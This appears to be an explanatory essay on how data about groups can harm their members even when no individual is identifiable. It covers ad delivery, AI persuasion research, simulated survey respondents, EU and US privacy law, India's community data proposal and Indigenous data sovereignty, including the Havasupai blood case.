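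The system relies on the kind of inference that the two sides disagreed about for the North Carolina voters. Meta uses the same statistical method to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes, in order to protect the groups concerned. It also adds noise to its measurements to protect individuals, and doesn't give anyone's sex or race to the software that adjusts the bids. The noise leaves the group totals usable but makes them harder for outsiders to check. The settlement's official reviewer, whom Meta pays, recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies and has no access to the underlying data.

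Imana and colleagues ran the same real advertisements with and without the system. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of each person reached, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

Imana and colleagues trace part of the problem to the settlement, which counts views rather than people. If 600 men and 400 women have each seen an apartment advertisement once, and the target is an even split, Meta could show it again to 200 of the same women. Each group would then have 600 views, but no more women would know about the apartment. Meta could also meet the target by showing the advertisement to fewer men. The settlement would also let Meta concentrate on small advertisers, because an advertisement with a thousand views counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta used all these loopholes. They also tested an alternative that divides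 the budget differently, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

The settlement does not cover political advertising. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) examined political ads on Facebook and Instagram in Europe and concluded that delivery software plays a central part in who sees them, beyond what the advertisers intended. The study accounted for the ads' content and targeting, but it did not run controlled tests as Ali and colleagues had, so it cannot establish that the software caused the gaps between men and women. It considers remedies including random delivery within the advertiser's chosen audience and separate auctions for political ads.

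### Whether tailored AI messages persuade better

Influencing a group requires both reaching it and persuading it. Language models can now write a different message for every group, or every person, at almost no cost.

The largest experiment suggests that personalisation matters less than many people fear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 language models, covering 707 issues. Personalising the conversation changed people's opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when told how to argue. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, and the most persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

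Another experiment from 2025 appears to show the opposite. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, sex, education and similar details, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those details, it was not clearly more persuasive than humans. This shows that a model can use such facts better than an ordinary person can. It is weaker evidence that tailoring beats a good general message, because the main comparison was with human debaters and the sample was less than a fiftieth the size of the British one.

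Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had compared general and tailored messages directly in 2024. They gave 8,587 people messages that GPT-4 had written on four political issues. The general messages moved opinions by 6.2 percentage points and the tailored ones by 4.8, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), by contrast, Sandra Matz and colleagues found an advantage for messages that ChatGPT had tailored to people's personalities and other traits. Across their studies, they mostly asked the 1,788 participants how persuasive they found a message, and such ratings are easier to shift than political opinions.

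In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin and colleagues tested a range of messages about two policies, none of them written by AI, and used the results to choose the best one for each kind of person. On one policy, this worked at least 70% better than other strategies, such as sending everyone the single best message. On the other, it had no clear advantage. Matching messages to several traits at once worked no better than using just one. A campaign may therefore get most of the benefit from knowing which of a few large groups someone belongs to, and individual privacy guarantees do not restrict that kind of knowledge.

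Field evidence is harder to interpret. In 2017 Matz, Kosinski and colleagues reported advertising experiments that reached 3.5 million Facebook users. Without seeing anyone's profile, the researchers asked Facebook to show advertisements to people who had liked pages associated with traits such as extraversion. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality brought up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But in the experiment that measured purchases, only about 390 of 3.1 million people bought anything. Dean Eckles and other critics pointed out that Facebook's delivery software had also chosen who saw each version, so the people in the matched and mismatched groups may have differed from the start.

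Public fear of such methods comes largely from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data on tens of millions of people and boasted of targeting voters by personality. Britain's data protection regulator later found that the company's methods were mostly standard and that some of its staff doubted their accuracy. Nobody has shown that the company changed the result of an election.

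Experiments show that AI can shift political opinions by several points in a single conversation, whether or not it has information about the person. They do not settle how dangerous a fully automated campaign would be. In such a campaign, software could write thousands of messages, test them on live audiences, and keep whatever worked for each group. It would not need a correct theory of what any group fears, because A/B tests would identify the most effective message. Advertising platforms already automate much of this for ordinary products.

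### Testing messages on simulated people

A campaign might not even need to test its messages on real people. If a language model can predict how a group will answer, an advertiser can test messages on simulated members of the group, without collecting any data that the real members could have withheld.

Language models predict the results of survey experiments surprisingly well on average. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play the participants in 70 American survey experiments that tested 476 effects on more than 100,000 real people. The correlation between its predictions and the real effects was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. It did about as well on unpublished studies, whose results it could not have memorised. That is accurate enough to help a campaign discard weak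 messages before spending any money.

Predicting the answers of particular groups is harder. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models' answers matched some groups poorly, such as widowed people and those over 65, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly. James Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT could reproduce average feelings towards various social groups, but that its simulated people agreed with one another more than real people do. The answers also changed when the researchers altered the wording slightly or repeated the exercise a few months later.

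Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson studied minorities more closely in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, comparing four models' answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities. When they asked a model to speak as, for example, a person with impaired vision, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined such people would say than to what those people said about themselves. The models also made members of each group sound too alike.

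Better data can reduce the problem. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a model imitate them from the transcripts. The imitations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Their accuracy also varied less across racial and political groups than that of imitations based only on demographic descriptions. But this method requires long interviews with people who agree to take part, which removes much of the appeal of simulating them.

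All of these studies used models that companies have since replaced, so the size of the errors today is uncertain. If the pattern persists, a company that tests its advertisements on a simulated minority will partly be testing them on other people's stereotypes, and may waste its money. The consequences are worse if a city council consults simulated residents about a clinic or a bus route, because real members of the minority could lose a service over opinions they never held.

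## What the law covers when no person is identifiable

If a minority lost a bus route because the city council had consulted simulated residents, European data protection law would offer its members little help, because the council would not have used information about any of them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. They can see this data, correct it and sometimes object to its use. The regulation does not cover anonymous data or many of the models trained on it, so these rights do not apply to them.

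### Where personal data ends

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, redrew this boundary in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the board adopted the draft in July 2026 and took public comments until the end of October, so details may still change.

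Data is personal only if it relates to someone and that person is identifiable. It can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The value of a house, for example, relates to the owner when a tax office uses it to set the owner's bill. A person is identifiable if someone could realistically distinguish them from others and treat them differently, even without knowing their name. The EDPB's example is the only person on a street who is wearing a black suit and walking a dog. A person counts as unidentifiable only if the chance of identifying them is insignificant, though it need not be zero.

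The guidelines contain three checks for anonymity:

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record with information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data.

Data that passes all three is anonymous. Data that fails one needs further analysis, and may still turn out to be anonymous.

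The third check matters most for groups. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be able to affect that person's rights or interests, depend on the data being tested, and be impossible to draw from general knowledge or facts about the whole population. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank's anonymised loan records show that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. The bank uses this pattern to classify a new applicant as high risk. The applicant was never in the records, so the inference is not meaningful in this sense and the records can remain anonymous.

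To check whether an inference depends on a person's data, the EDPB suggests that the data's owner run the anonymisation twice, once with that person's record and once without it. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from the population and not from that person. Differential privacy and the test for group harm rely on the same comparison. The guidelines therefore exclude the inferences that cause group harm.

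This comparison gives an odd result for Bob, because a count of his relatives revealed his infection without using any of his own records. Nine relatives are too few to be the "population at large", which the EDPB describes as a large group. The guidelines do not clearly settle whether such a count is personal data about Bob.

### What the GDPR still covers

A prediction can be personal data even if the records behind it are anonymous. A bank's conclusion about an applicant, for example, is about an identified person, so the applicant can ask to see it. The GDPR also restricts important decisions made by software alone. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

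The GDPR therefore covers the bank's use of the pattern on a particular applicant, but not the discovery of the pattern, its sale to other banks or its use in deciding where to open branches. A resident of the town of 10,000 could ask the insurer for the data it used to set their premium. They might learn that the insurer used their address and the town's illness rate, and since both are correct, they would have little basis for a complaint.

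A model can also count as anonymous or as personal data depending on what someone can extract from it. The EDPB warns that attackers can recover personal data from supposedly anonymous models. But an attack that reveals only the share of women among a hospital's patients would not by itself make the model personal data, because that share is not specific to any patient.

### When the same file is personal for one holder and anonymous for another

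In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, a dispute between the EU's data protection supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an agency that deals with failing banks. According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the dispute followed the 2017 rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The agency invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It then passed comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the agency could trace. It had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

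According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court found that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. The agency had to judge its duty to inform people from its own viewpoint at the time it collected the comments, and it knew who had written them. But the court accepted that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone.

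*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) calls this a relative approach. The EDPB applies it to a hospital that gives coded patient records to an independent research institute. The records are personal data for the hospital but may be anonymous for the institute. If the institute is likely to pass them to someone who can identify the patients, they become personal data for the institute too. If the records stay anonymous for the institute, it could study the patients by ethnicity or neighbourhood with no duties under the GDPR.

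In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a relative definition of personal data into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*, the regulation would have applied only to organisations able to re-identify the person. The Commission presented this as codifying the court's rulings. The European data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that it would significantly narrow the concept.

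The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the new definition in October 2026. It agreed to keep the existing one and add standards for coded data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had yet to settle its position, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after Parliament decides.

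Another part of the Council's text may matter more for groups. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb objects in its statement *AI* (2026) that this part would generally let companies use personal data to develop AI without consent, and considers the safeguards empty because they repeat existing duties. If noyb is right, companies would find it easier to learn patterns from some people and apply them to others. Neither side of the dispute over the definition proposes rights for people who are affected by data but not identifiable from it.

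### Google's search records

A recent release of search data shows how these rules work in practice. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines so that they can compete. The data must be anonymous, and in July 2026 the Commission specified how Alphabet should achieve this:

- It removes account, device and internet addresses, and keeps the day of each search but not the time.
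- It deletes unusually long searches and any search containing a name or other item that 50 or fewer signed-in users had searched for in the previous 13 months.
- It sorts searches by day, language, type of device and region, and each of the resulting sets must represent at least 1,000 signed-in users.
- It splits each person's history into fragments of at most three related searches.

d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, tested whether these measures hid who had searched. Between October 19 and November 9, a team of six tried to find the searches of 98,501 real people in six countries. Many of these people had spoken at conferences or competed in sports events. The team collected public details about them, such as their employers, home towns and travel dates, then used Google's Gemini to look for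 matching searches.

The team proposed matches for 1,972 people, and Alphabet confirmed at least one correct fragment for 93 of them, or 0.094% of all the people targeted. The researchers had set a limit of 0.47%, based on existing privacy standards and an assumption that five separate teams might attack the data. Each success took about three hours and cost about €105 in labour, which the researchers considered too little to deter anyone. But an attacker without Alphabet's help could not have told the 93 correct matches from the far larger number of wrong or unresolved ones.

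The low rate is good evidence that a stranger would struggle to identify a chosen person. The study's ethics rules excluded attacks that rely on already knowing things about the person, so the rate is weaker evidence about friends and relatives, who might recognise someone's searches. If all the unresolved cases had been correct, the rate would have been 0.867%, well above the limit. Alphabet paid for the study, but the main result does not obviously serve its interests, since the company had told the Commission that its own testers identified several people in less than two hours under a draft of the measures.

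The measures protect the people who search, but not the people they search for. For example, a search for a well-known lawyer and a disease might remain in the data and reveal or suggest something about the lawyer. The Commission acknowledges that the data will contain personal information of this kind, so the GDPR still applies to the search engines that receive it. d'Entremont and colleagues also point out that the Commission's tests do not explicitly cover inferences, even ones about the searchers.

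Facts about groups remain easy to find. Suppose that on one day a region's Romanian-language phone searches make up 25,000 fragments, and 500 of them concern debt. If people search independently, chance would rarely change that number by more than about 45. A recipient could measure quite precisely how worried the region's Romanian speakers are about debt, and track this from day to day. In August 2026, more than 95% of the fragments belonged to sets at least this large. A larger minimum set size hides each searcher better but also makes the group's figures more reliable.

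The limits on what recipients may do with the data give groups some protection. Recipients can use it only to improve their search services, must keep it separate from other data, and can pass it on only to contractors under the same restrictions, so a lender could not legally buy it to find indebted communities. But the Commission imposed these limits mainly to prevent re-identification. A search engine might still learn to show Romanian speakers more advertisements for loans if that counted as improving its service.

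### The AI Act's bans

Some European laws restrict a practice whether or not it uses personal data. The AI Act contains several bans that mention groups and several that do not. Its first bans took effect in February 2025.

One of the act's bans covers biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by physical characteristics such as their faces or voices. It applies to systems that "individually" categorise people to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The Commission's guidelines on the act indicate that the ban does not cover categorising a whole crowd without assessing each person. A camera system that estimated the ethnic make-up of a demonstration might therefore escape the ban, although police could use the result to decide which demonstrations to break up. The list of banned inferences does not include sex, age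 or disability.

The law also bans police and others from predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. This ban generally does not cover place-based policing, such as PredPol's 500-foot squares. According to the Commission's guidelines, such software assesses an area rather than a particular person, but the ban could apply if police then used the area's score to profile someone who lived there. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a broader ban that covered risk assessments of "groups" and mentioned a person's location, but negotiators left those words out of the final law.

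The act is more useful against manipulation. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if the systems seriously distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The Commission gives the example of software that targets predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in severe financial difficulty. A company could break this rule without knowing anyone's name. The act's ban on social scoring also mentions groups, and covers unjustified or disproportionate treatment based on people's behaviour or predicted characteristics.

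These bans apply only to AI systems, and the thresholds are high. They would not cover the insurer in the town of 10,000 if it used a spreadsheet to raise its premiums. Even if it used AI, higher premiums based on accurate figures would probably not count as manipulation or social scoring.

### Limits on targeting

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data, including health, religion, ethnicity, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that sensitive data includes data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact, such as a partner's name that reveals a person's sexual orientation. A platform therefore cannot avoid the ban simply by giving an audience a harmless-sounding name.

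The rule still leaves large gaps. Poverty, loneliness and recent bereavement are not on the list, so a platform could sell access to the "strugglers and strivers – credit reliant" audience without breaking the rule. The rule also covers only profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate individuals. An advertiser can reach many people with diabetes without profiling anyone by paying for space beside articles about diabetes.

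Political advertisements face stricter limits. Under an EU regulation that took effect in October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target these ads online must have collected it directly from the people concerned, with their explicit consent to its use for political advertising. Profiling with sensitive data is forbidden even with consent. Sponsors and publishers must also disclose which groups they target, which could help a community notice that a campaign is trying to frighten it. But a party can still put up posters in a neighbourhood where most people share a religion, or advertise on a radio station with an older audience, because neither requires data about an identifiable person. Meta and Google responded to the regulation by ending political advertising on their services in the EU.

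### Suing for many people at once

Collective court actions can help when a practice harms each person too little for them to sue individually. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled for a German consumer federation against Meta, deciding that national law may let such associations sue over GDPR breaches without a request from anyone affected. The association doesn't have to name the victims, and describing a category of people may be enough.

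That ruling makes it easier to bring a claim but does not create new grounds for one. If the data is anonymous, the GDPR has not been broken, and people have no claim under it however many of them join together. An EU directive on collective actions also covers breaches of the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. An association could therefore try to stop a lender from using AI to exploit a vulnerable group. But the directive protects people only as consumers, so residents who object to police patrols cannot use it.

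### American states and research ethics boards

California's consumer privacy law makes a distinction similar to the EU's. It covers inferences that a company uses to build a profile of a consumer, and the state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that consumers have a right to see them. The law excludes "aggregate consumer information", meaning facts about a group, such as the town's illness rate, that nobody can reasonably link to a particular consumer or household.

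Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 forbids anyone to use a geofence, or virtual boundary, within 2,000 feet of a place that provides health care to track patients, collect health data or send advertisements about health care. Advertisers use geofences to send messages to every phone in an area. In 2017 Massachusetts reached a settlement with Copley Advertising, which had directed anti-abortion messages at phones near clinics. The sender may not know who is inside the boundary, and usually doesn't need to. Washington's ban works because it prohibits a harmful practice whether or not anyone is identified. But it covers only health care, so a lender could still put a geofence around a pawnshop.

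A federal regulation discourages research ethics boards, which review studies on people, from considering harm to groups. The regulation, 45 CFR 46.111, requires boards to weigh a study's risks to its subjects against its benefits, but bars them from considering "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A board reviewing a study of crime and ethnicity would have to consider whether a participant's answers could leak, but not whether politicians might use the findings against an entire community. Research that uses only data in which nobody is identifiable often needs no review.

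This restriction exists because nobody can reliably predict what others will do with a discovery, and a board with the power to judge social effects could block research whose likely conclusions its members disliked. Studies that show discrimination, for example, often embarrass powerful institutions.

Stanford University has tried to fill the gap without giving ethics boards that power. Under its Ethics and Society Review, researchers who apply to certain AI funding programmes must describe how their work could harm society or particular groups and how they will reduce those harms. A panel from several disciplines comments, and the researchers receive no money until they complete the process. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and that harm to minority groups was among its most common concerns. In a survey, 58% of the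 researchers felt the review had influenced their project's design. That is encouraging, but it reflects the researchers' impressions and doesn't show that any community was better off. The panel also cannot control how others use published findings.

### Limiting what a model is for

Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want to regulate models even when they contain no personal data. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, they imagine medical researchers who train a model to detect depression from speech. Psychiatric patients volunteer recordings to help improve diagnosis. An insurer or a company that assesses job interviews could later obtain the model and use it against other people with depression. Deleting one volunteer's recording would hardly change the model, so this is a group harm.

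The GDPR already has a principle of purpose limitation, under which an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally cannot use it for an incompatible one. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that this protection can disappear when researchers anonymise the recordings, or when the model itself counts as anonymous. The AI Act does not fill the gap, in their view, because it does not treat the reuse of a model as a risk in itself. They propose two versions of a new rule:

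1. Companies and researchers may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected.
2. They may train a model on a data set only if the purpose of the model is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected.

The first version continues to apply when the model changes owners, so the insurer could not use the depression detector even after buying it legally. The second applies when someone trains the model and would not by itself stop a buyer from using it for a new purpose. Under either version, a regulator could act before anyone had used the model on an applicant.

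But the gap is narrower than the depression example suggests. A company that runs the detector on a recording of an identifiable applicant is processing that person's data, and a prediction about their mental health is sensitive information under the GDPR, so the company would need a legal justification, such as explicit consent. The proposal would add the most protection where applicants don't know about the analysis, or where the company uses the detector on groups without identifying anyone.

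General-purpose AI creates a more serious difficulty, because developers train language models on text that millions of people wrote for many different reasons, then sell the models for almost any use. The first version would probably make most such models illegal if applied strictly, but it would prevent very little if it allowed a purpose as broad as "providing AI services". Legislators could exempt these models, but the insurer might then use one to look for signs of depression in transcripts.

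The rule might also block useful work. A detector built for depression may also recognise early Parkinson's disease, and the original volunteers might welcome this use. Asking for their consent again would be slow, and impossible if the researchers had deleted their names to protect them. A regulator could approve beneficial new uses, but it would have to decide which ones qualify.

Finally, the rule depends on the purpose for which someone collected the data, and that purpose may be a bad one. An insurer that openly gathers speech recordings to set its prices could still use the resulting model to set them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier published their proposal in journal articles in 2024 and 2025, and the EU has not adopted it. The rule would work best for specialised models trained on data that people gave for a clear purpose, such as medical research, where it would also help keep volunteers'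 trust.

### India's plan for community data

India came closer to giving groups rights over anonymous data. In 2019 its government appointed a committee on non-personal data, led by Kris Gopalakrishnan, a founder of the software company Infosys. The committee published a draft report in July 2020 and a revised one in December. It proposed that communities have rights over data about them even if no member was identifiable. A community could be any group of people who had common interests and dealt with one another, such as the residents of a neighbourhood.

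The community would act through a trustee, which the revised version required to be a public body or non-profit organisation. The trustee could ask companies to share valuable data for the community's benefit and would have a duty to protect the community from harm. Under such a scheme, residents of the town of 10,000 might have complained to a regulator about the insurer's use of their illness rate without showing that anyone had identified a patient.

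Critics doubted that protecting communities was the main aim. Much of the plan concerned the economic value of data. It would have required large companies to share some of their data with Indian businesses and public bodies. Companies objected that this would expose trade secrets and discourage them from investing in data collection.

The choice of trustee was also a problem. The committee suggested that the health ministry could represent people with diabetes in matters involving diabetes data. That might work for planning clinics, but a ministry would poorly represent a religious minority that feared the government. The definition of a community was so broad that several trustees might claim the same data. But people in an algorithmic group would probably not qualify, since they rarely interact with one another.

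The plan never became law. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee recommended a single law for personal and non-personal data, but the government withdrew the bill the following August. A separate draft policy in 2022 covered access to the government's own anonymous data and gave communities no comparable rights. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers only data about identifiable people.

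## Indigenous data sovereignty and collective consent

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have authority over data about their people, lands and knowledge. They usually exercise this authority through collective consent, which means that a researcher needs permission from the people's own institutions as well as from each participant. Many Indigenous peoples already have a membership roll, a government and land from which they can expel outsiders, whereas India's committee had to define communities and then find trustees for them.

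The claim to Indigenous data sovereignty rests mainly on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. The declaration recognises a right of self-determination and a right to control cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including human genetic resources. It also requires governments to seek a people's free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. The declaration does not mention data, but supporters argue that nobody can run clinics, schools or fisheries without information about them, so a right to self-government has to include authority over that information. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, an advisory panel of seven experts, considers both self-determination and prior consent in relation to data.

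The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is not a treaty, but Canada and British Columbia have passed statutes that commit them to bring their laws into line with it. Because of these statutes, *AI Reflections*, a teaching guide from the University of British Columbia, describes Indigenous data sovereignty as part of Canadian law. That is probably too strong, since a First Nation that objected to a company's use of its data would still have to persuade a court that the declaration covers that use.

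The claim applies to much more data than data protection law does. Imperial College London's *Understanding the CARE Principles* (2026) quotes a definition of Indigenous data that covers information in any format that affects Indigenous peoples, collectively or individually. A wildlife survey, an oral history and an anonymous average all count. If the town of 10,000 were an Indigenous nation, its illness rate would be Indigenous data even though it identifies nobody.

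### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an Arizona State University anthropologist who had worked with them since 1963, to look into an apparent diabetes epidemic. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008) recounts that Martin recruited a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai probably would not be interested, though he did not rule it out. Almost immediately, she prepared a successful grant application to study schizophrenia in the tribe.

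The tribal council approved a study of diabetes, and between 1990 and 1992 researchers took blood from more than 200 people. The diabetes work soon ended. Markow reported in 1991 that the tribe's members were too genetically similar for her to conclude that genes explained the disease. But researchers in Arizona and elsewhere kept using the samples, to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America. Kabata (2024) reports in *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* that an investigation found 23 publications based on the blood, only eight of them about diabetes.

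In March 2003, Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a graduate student's defence of one of the resulting dissertations. She asked how he had obtained the donors' permission and got no clear answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation.

The two sides disagreed about what the donors had consented to. The consent form described research on "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which could include schizophrenia. ICT's *Havasupai blood case lives on* quotes Markow's lawyer as saying that Markow had also prepared a script for donors that named schizophrenia and depression. The tribe disputed that everyone had heard it. Even on Markow's account, a form about disorders does not seem to cover a study of where the tribe's ancestors came from.

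The tribe sued in 2004, as did Tilousi and 51 others. The tribe offered to settle for $50 million and the individuals for $10 million. The tribe also tried to sue on behalf of its members, but a federal court dismissed that claim. A state court then threw out both cases because the letters announcing them had not given enough facts to justify the settlement amounts. The appeals court revived the cases in 2008, and the parties settled before any court ruled on whether the university had wronged the tribe.

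The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced in a joint statement that the university had apologised and would return the blood. The university would also help the tribe seek money for a clinic and a high school, and members would be eligible for scholarships. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, put the payment at $700,000 for 41 people, or about $17,000 each, which left out most of the donors.

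### What removing names would not have changed

Better protection of individuals would have prevented some of the harm. The tribe complained that the university had published private genetic data. The researchers had also collected handprints and family trees, which are hard to make anonymous in a community of about 650 people.

Differential privacy would not have prevented the conclusions about the tribe. Suppose that 60 of 200 donors carried some gene variant and that the university had published the count with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1. There would have been a more than 99% chance that the published share fell between 27.5% and 32.5%, close to the true 30%. If any one donor had refused to give blood, the conclusions in the papers on inbreeding would have been the same for that donor's people.

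The migration research hurt the tribe differently, by contradicting the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* describes this belief as the source of their sovereignty and their claim to be the canyon's guardians. In American law their land depends on federal orders and statutes, so the research probably threatened their religion and identity more than their title. A court would struggle to set damages for that kind of harm. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (2016) argues that American law does not recognise the harm done by research that ignores the spiritual value of blood.

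Some of the damage may have been medical. In the *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief*, the plaintiffs' lawyers (Flores, Hanlon and colleagues, 2008) wrote that their clients had become afraid to visit the clinic or give blood for diagnosis. No court tested this claim, but diabetes was so common in the community that even if only a few people stayed away, some could have become seriously ill. The plaintiffs were afraid because researchers had broken their trust, and anonymizing the samples would not have restored it.

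Anonymity can even make such research easier. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that American regulators have exempted specimens from the rules on human subjects once researchers can no longer link them to a person. A laboratory could therefore remove the donors' names from its samples, keep the label "Havasupai" and begin a new study without asking anyone's permission. Removing the tribe's name too would reduce the stigma, but it would make a study of the tribe's origins pointless, and the laboratory would still be using the blood in a way the tribe had not allowed.

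### From OCAP to CARE

First Nations in Canada had been working on this problem since before the Havasupai lawsuits. In 1998, while designing a health survey of their own, they developed four principles known as OCAP:

- **Ownership:** a community owns information about itself collectively, as a person owns their personal information.
- **Control:** the community has a say at every stage of research, from the choice of questions to the publication of results.
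- **Access:** its members can obtain data about the community wherever it is, and the community decides who else can.
- **Possession:** the community, or someone it trusts, physically holds the data.

Possession makes the other three OCAP principles (ownership, control and access) enforceable. If a health ministry keeps a community's survey answers on its own server, the community depends on the ministry to honour any promise about who sees them. A ministry that wants answers held by a First Nations organisation has to ask for them and accept conditions, such as letting the community read a report before publication.

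OCAP belongs to First Nations. The best-known standard for Indigenous peoples generally is the CARE principles, which an international group of researchers drafted at a workshop in Botswana in 2018. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* presents them as a response to the open-data movement and its FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The alliance objects that such principles encourage sharing while ignoring history and differences in power.

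Suppose a university has a database of plants that an Indigenous people uses as medicines. To make it FAIR, the university would give it a permanent identifier, a searchable description, a format that other software can read, and clear terms for reuse. FAIR does not require the university to open the database to everyone, but it does not address whether the university should be the one to decide who gets access.

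CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Collective benefit means that the people should gain from the database, perhaps through a share of the income from any drug it leads to. Authority to control means that their own institutions decide who can use it and how it describes them. Responsibility requires the university to show publicly how its work supports them. Ethics makes their rights and wellbeing the main concern throughout the life of the data, including when someone proposes a new use decades later. Carroll, Garba and colleagues intended institutions to follow both CARE and the FAIR data principles (*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, 2020). For example, the university could make the database's existence public while the people decide who can use it.

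Institutions have widely adopted CARE. *CARE Directs Us Home*, a communiqué the Global Indigenous Data Alliance posted in July 2025, reports that governments, universities and tribal nations have used it in their policies. The communiqué gives no examples of misuse, but it seems to respond to a risk that institutions will cite CARE without involving the people concerned. It calls CARE a minimum standard. A people's own rules, where they exist, come first, and an institution needs working arrangements that make it accountable to particular rights-holders. A university that mentions CARE in its data policy but never contacts the people in the plant example would not meet that standard.

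### Review boards and labels

A community can give or refuse collective consent through a review board. The Navajo Nation has run one since 1996. Researchers who want to work there need local support as well as the board's approval, and they must submit their manuscripts before publication. In Canada, the Nuu-chah-nulth set up a committee after an experience much like that of the Havasupai. According to Kabata, a researcher collected 833 vials of Nuu-chah-nulth blood in 1985 to study arthritis, then took the samples to Utah and Oxford, where other scientists used them to study viruses and ancestry. The community found out in 2000 and protested. In January 2004, the samples went back to the University of British Columbia, where the researcher had worked in 1985.

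Boards have most power over researchers who need to visit, and find it harder to control those who already have the samples. A tribe can refuse entry to its land, and US federal research rules allow for tribal laws that give participants extra protection. Protection also depends heavily on how precise the rules are. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a review of 38 guidelines, found that many called for protecting communities without specifying how. Some recommended asking for broad consent to "future research", which is close to what went wrong in Arizona.

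Local Contexts, an organisation founded in 2010, offers labels that stay attached to the data. A community writes its own version of a label to explain, for example, that a song belongs to a certain season or that nobody should use a recording commercially. The Passamaquoddy, a people in Maine and New Brunswick, have added labels to the Library of Congress's online copies of recordings that an anthropologist made on wax cylinders in 1890. Anyone who finds the recordings can see whose they are and how the Passamaquoddy want them treated.

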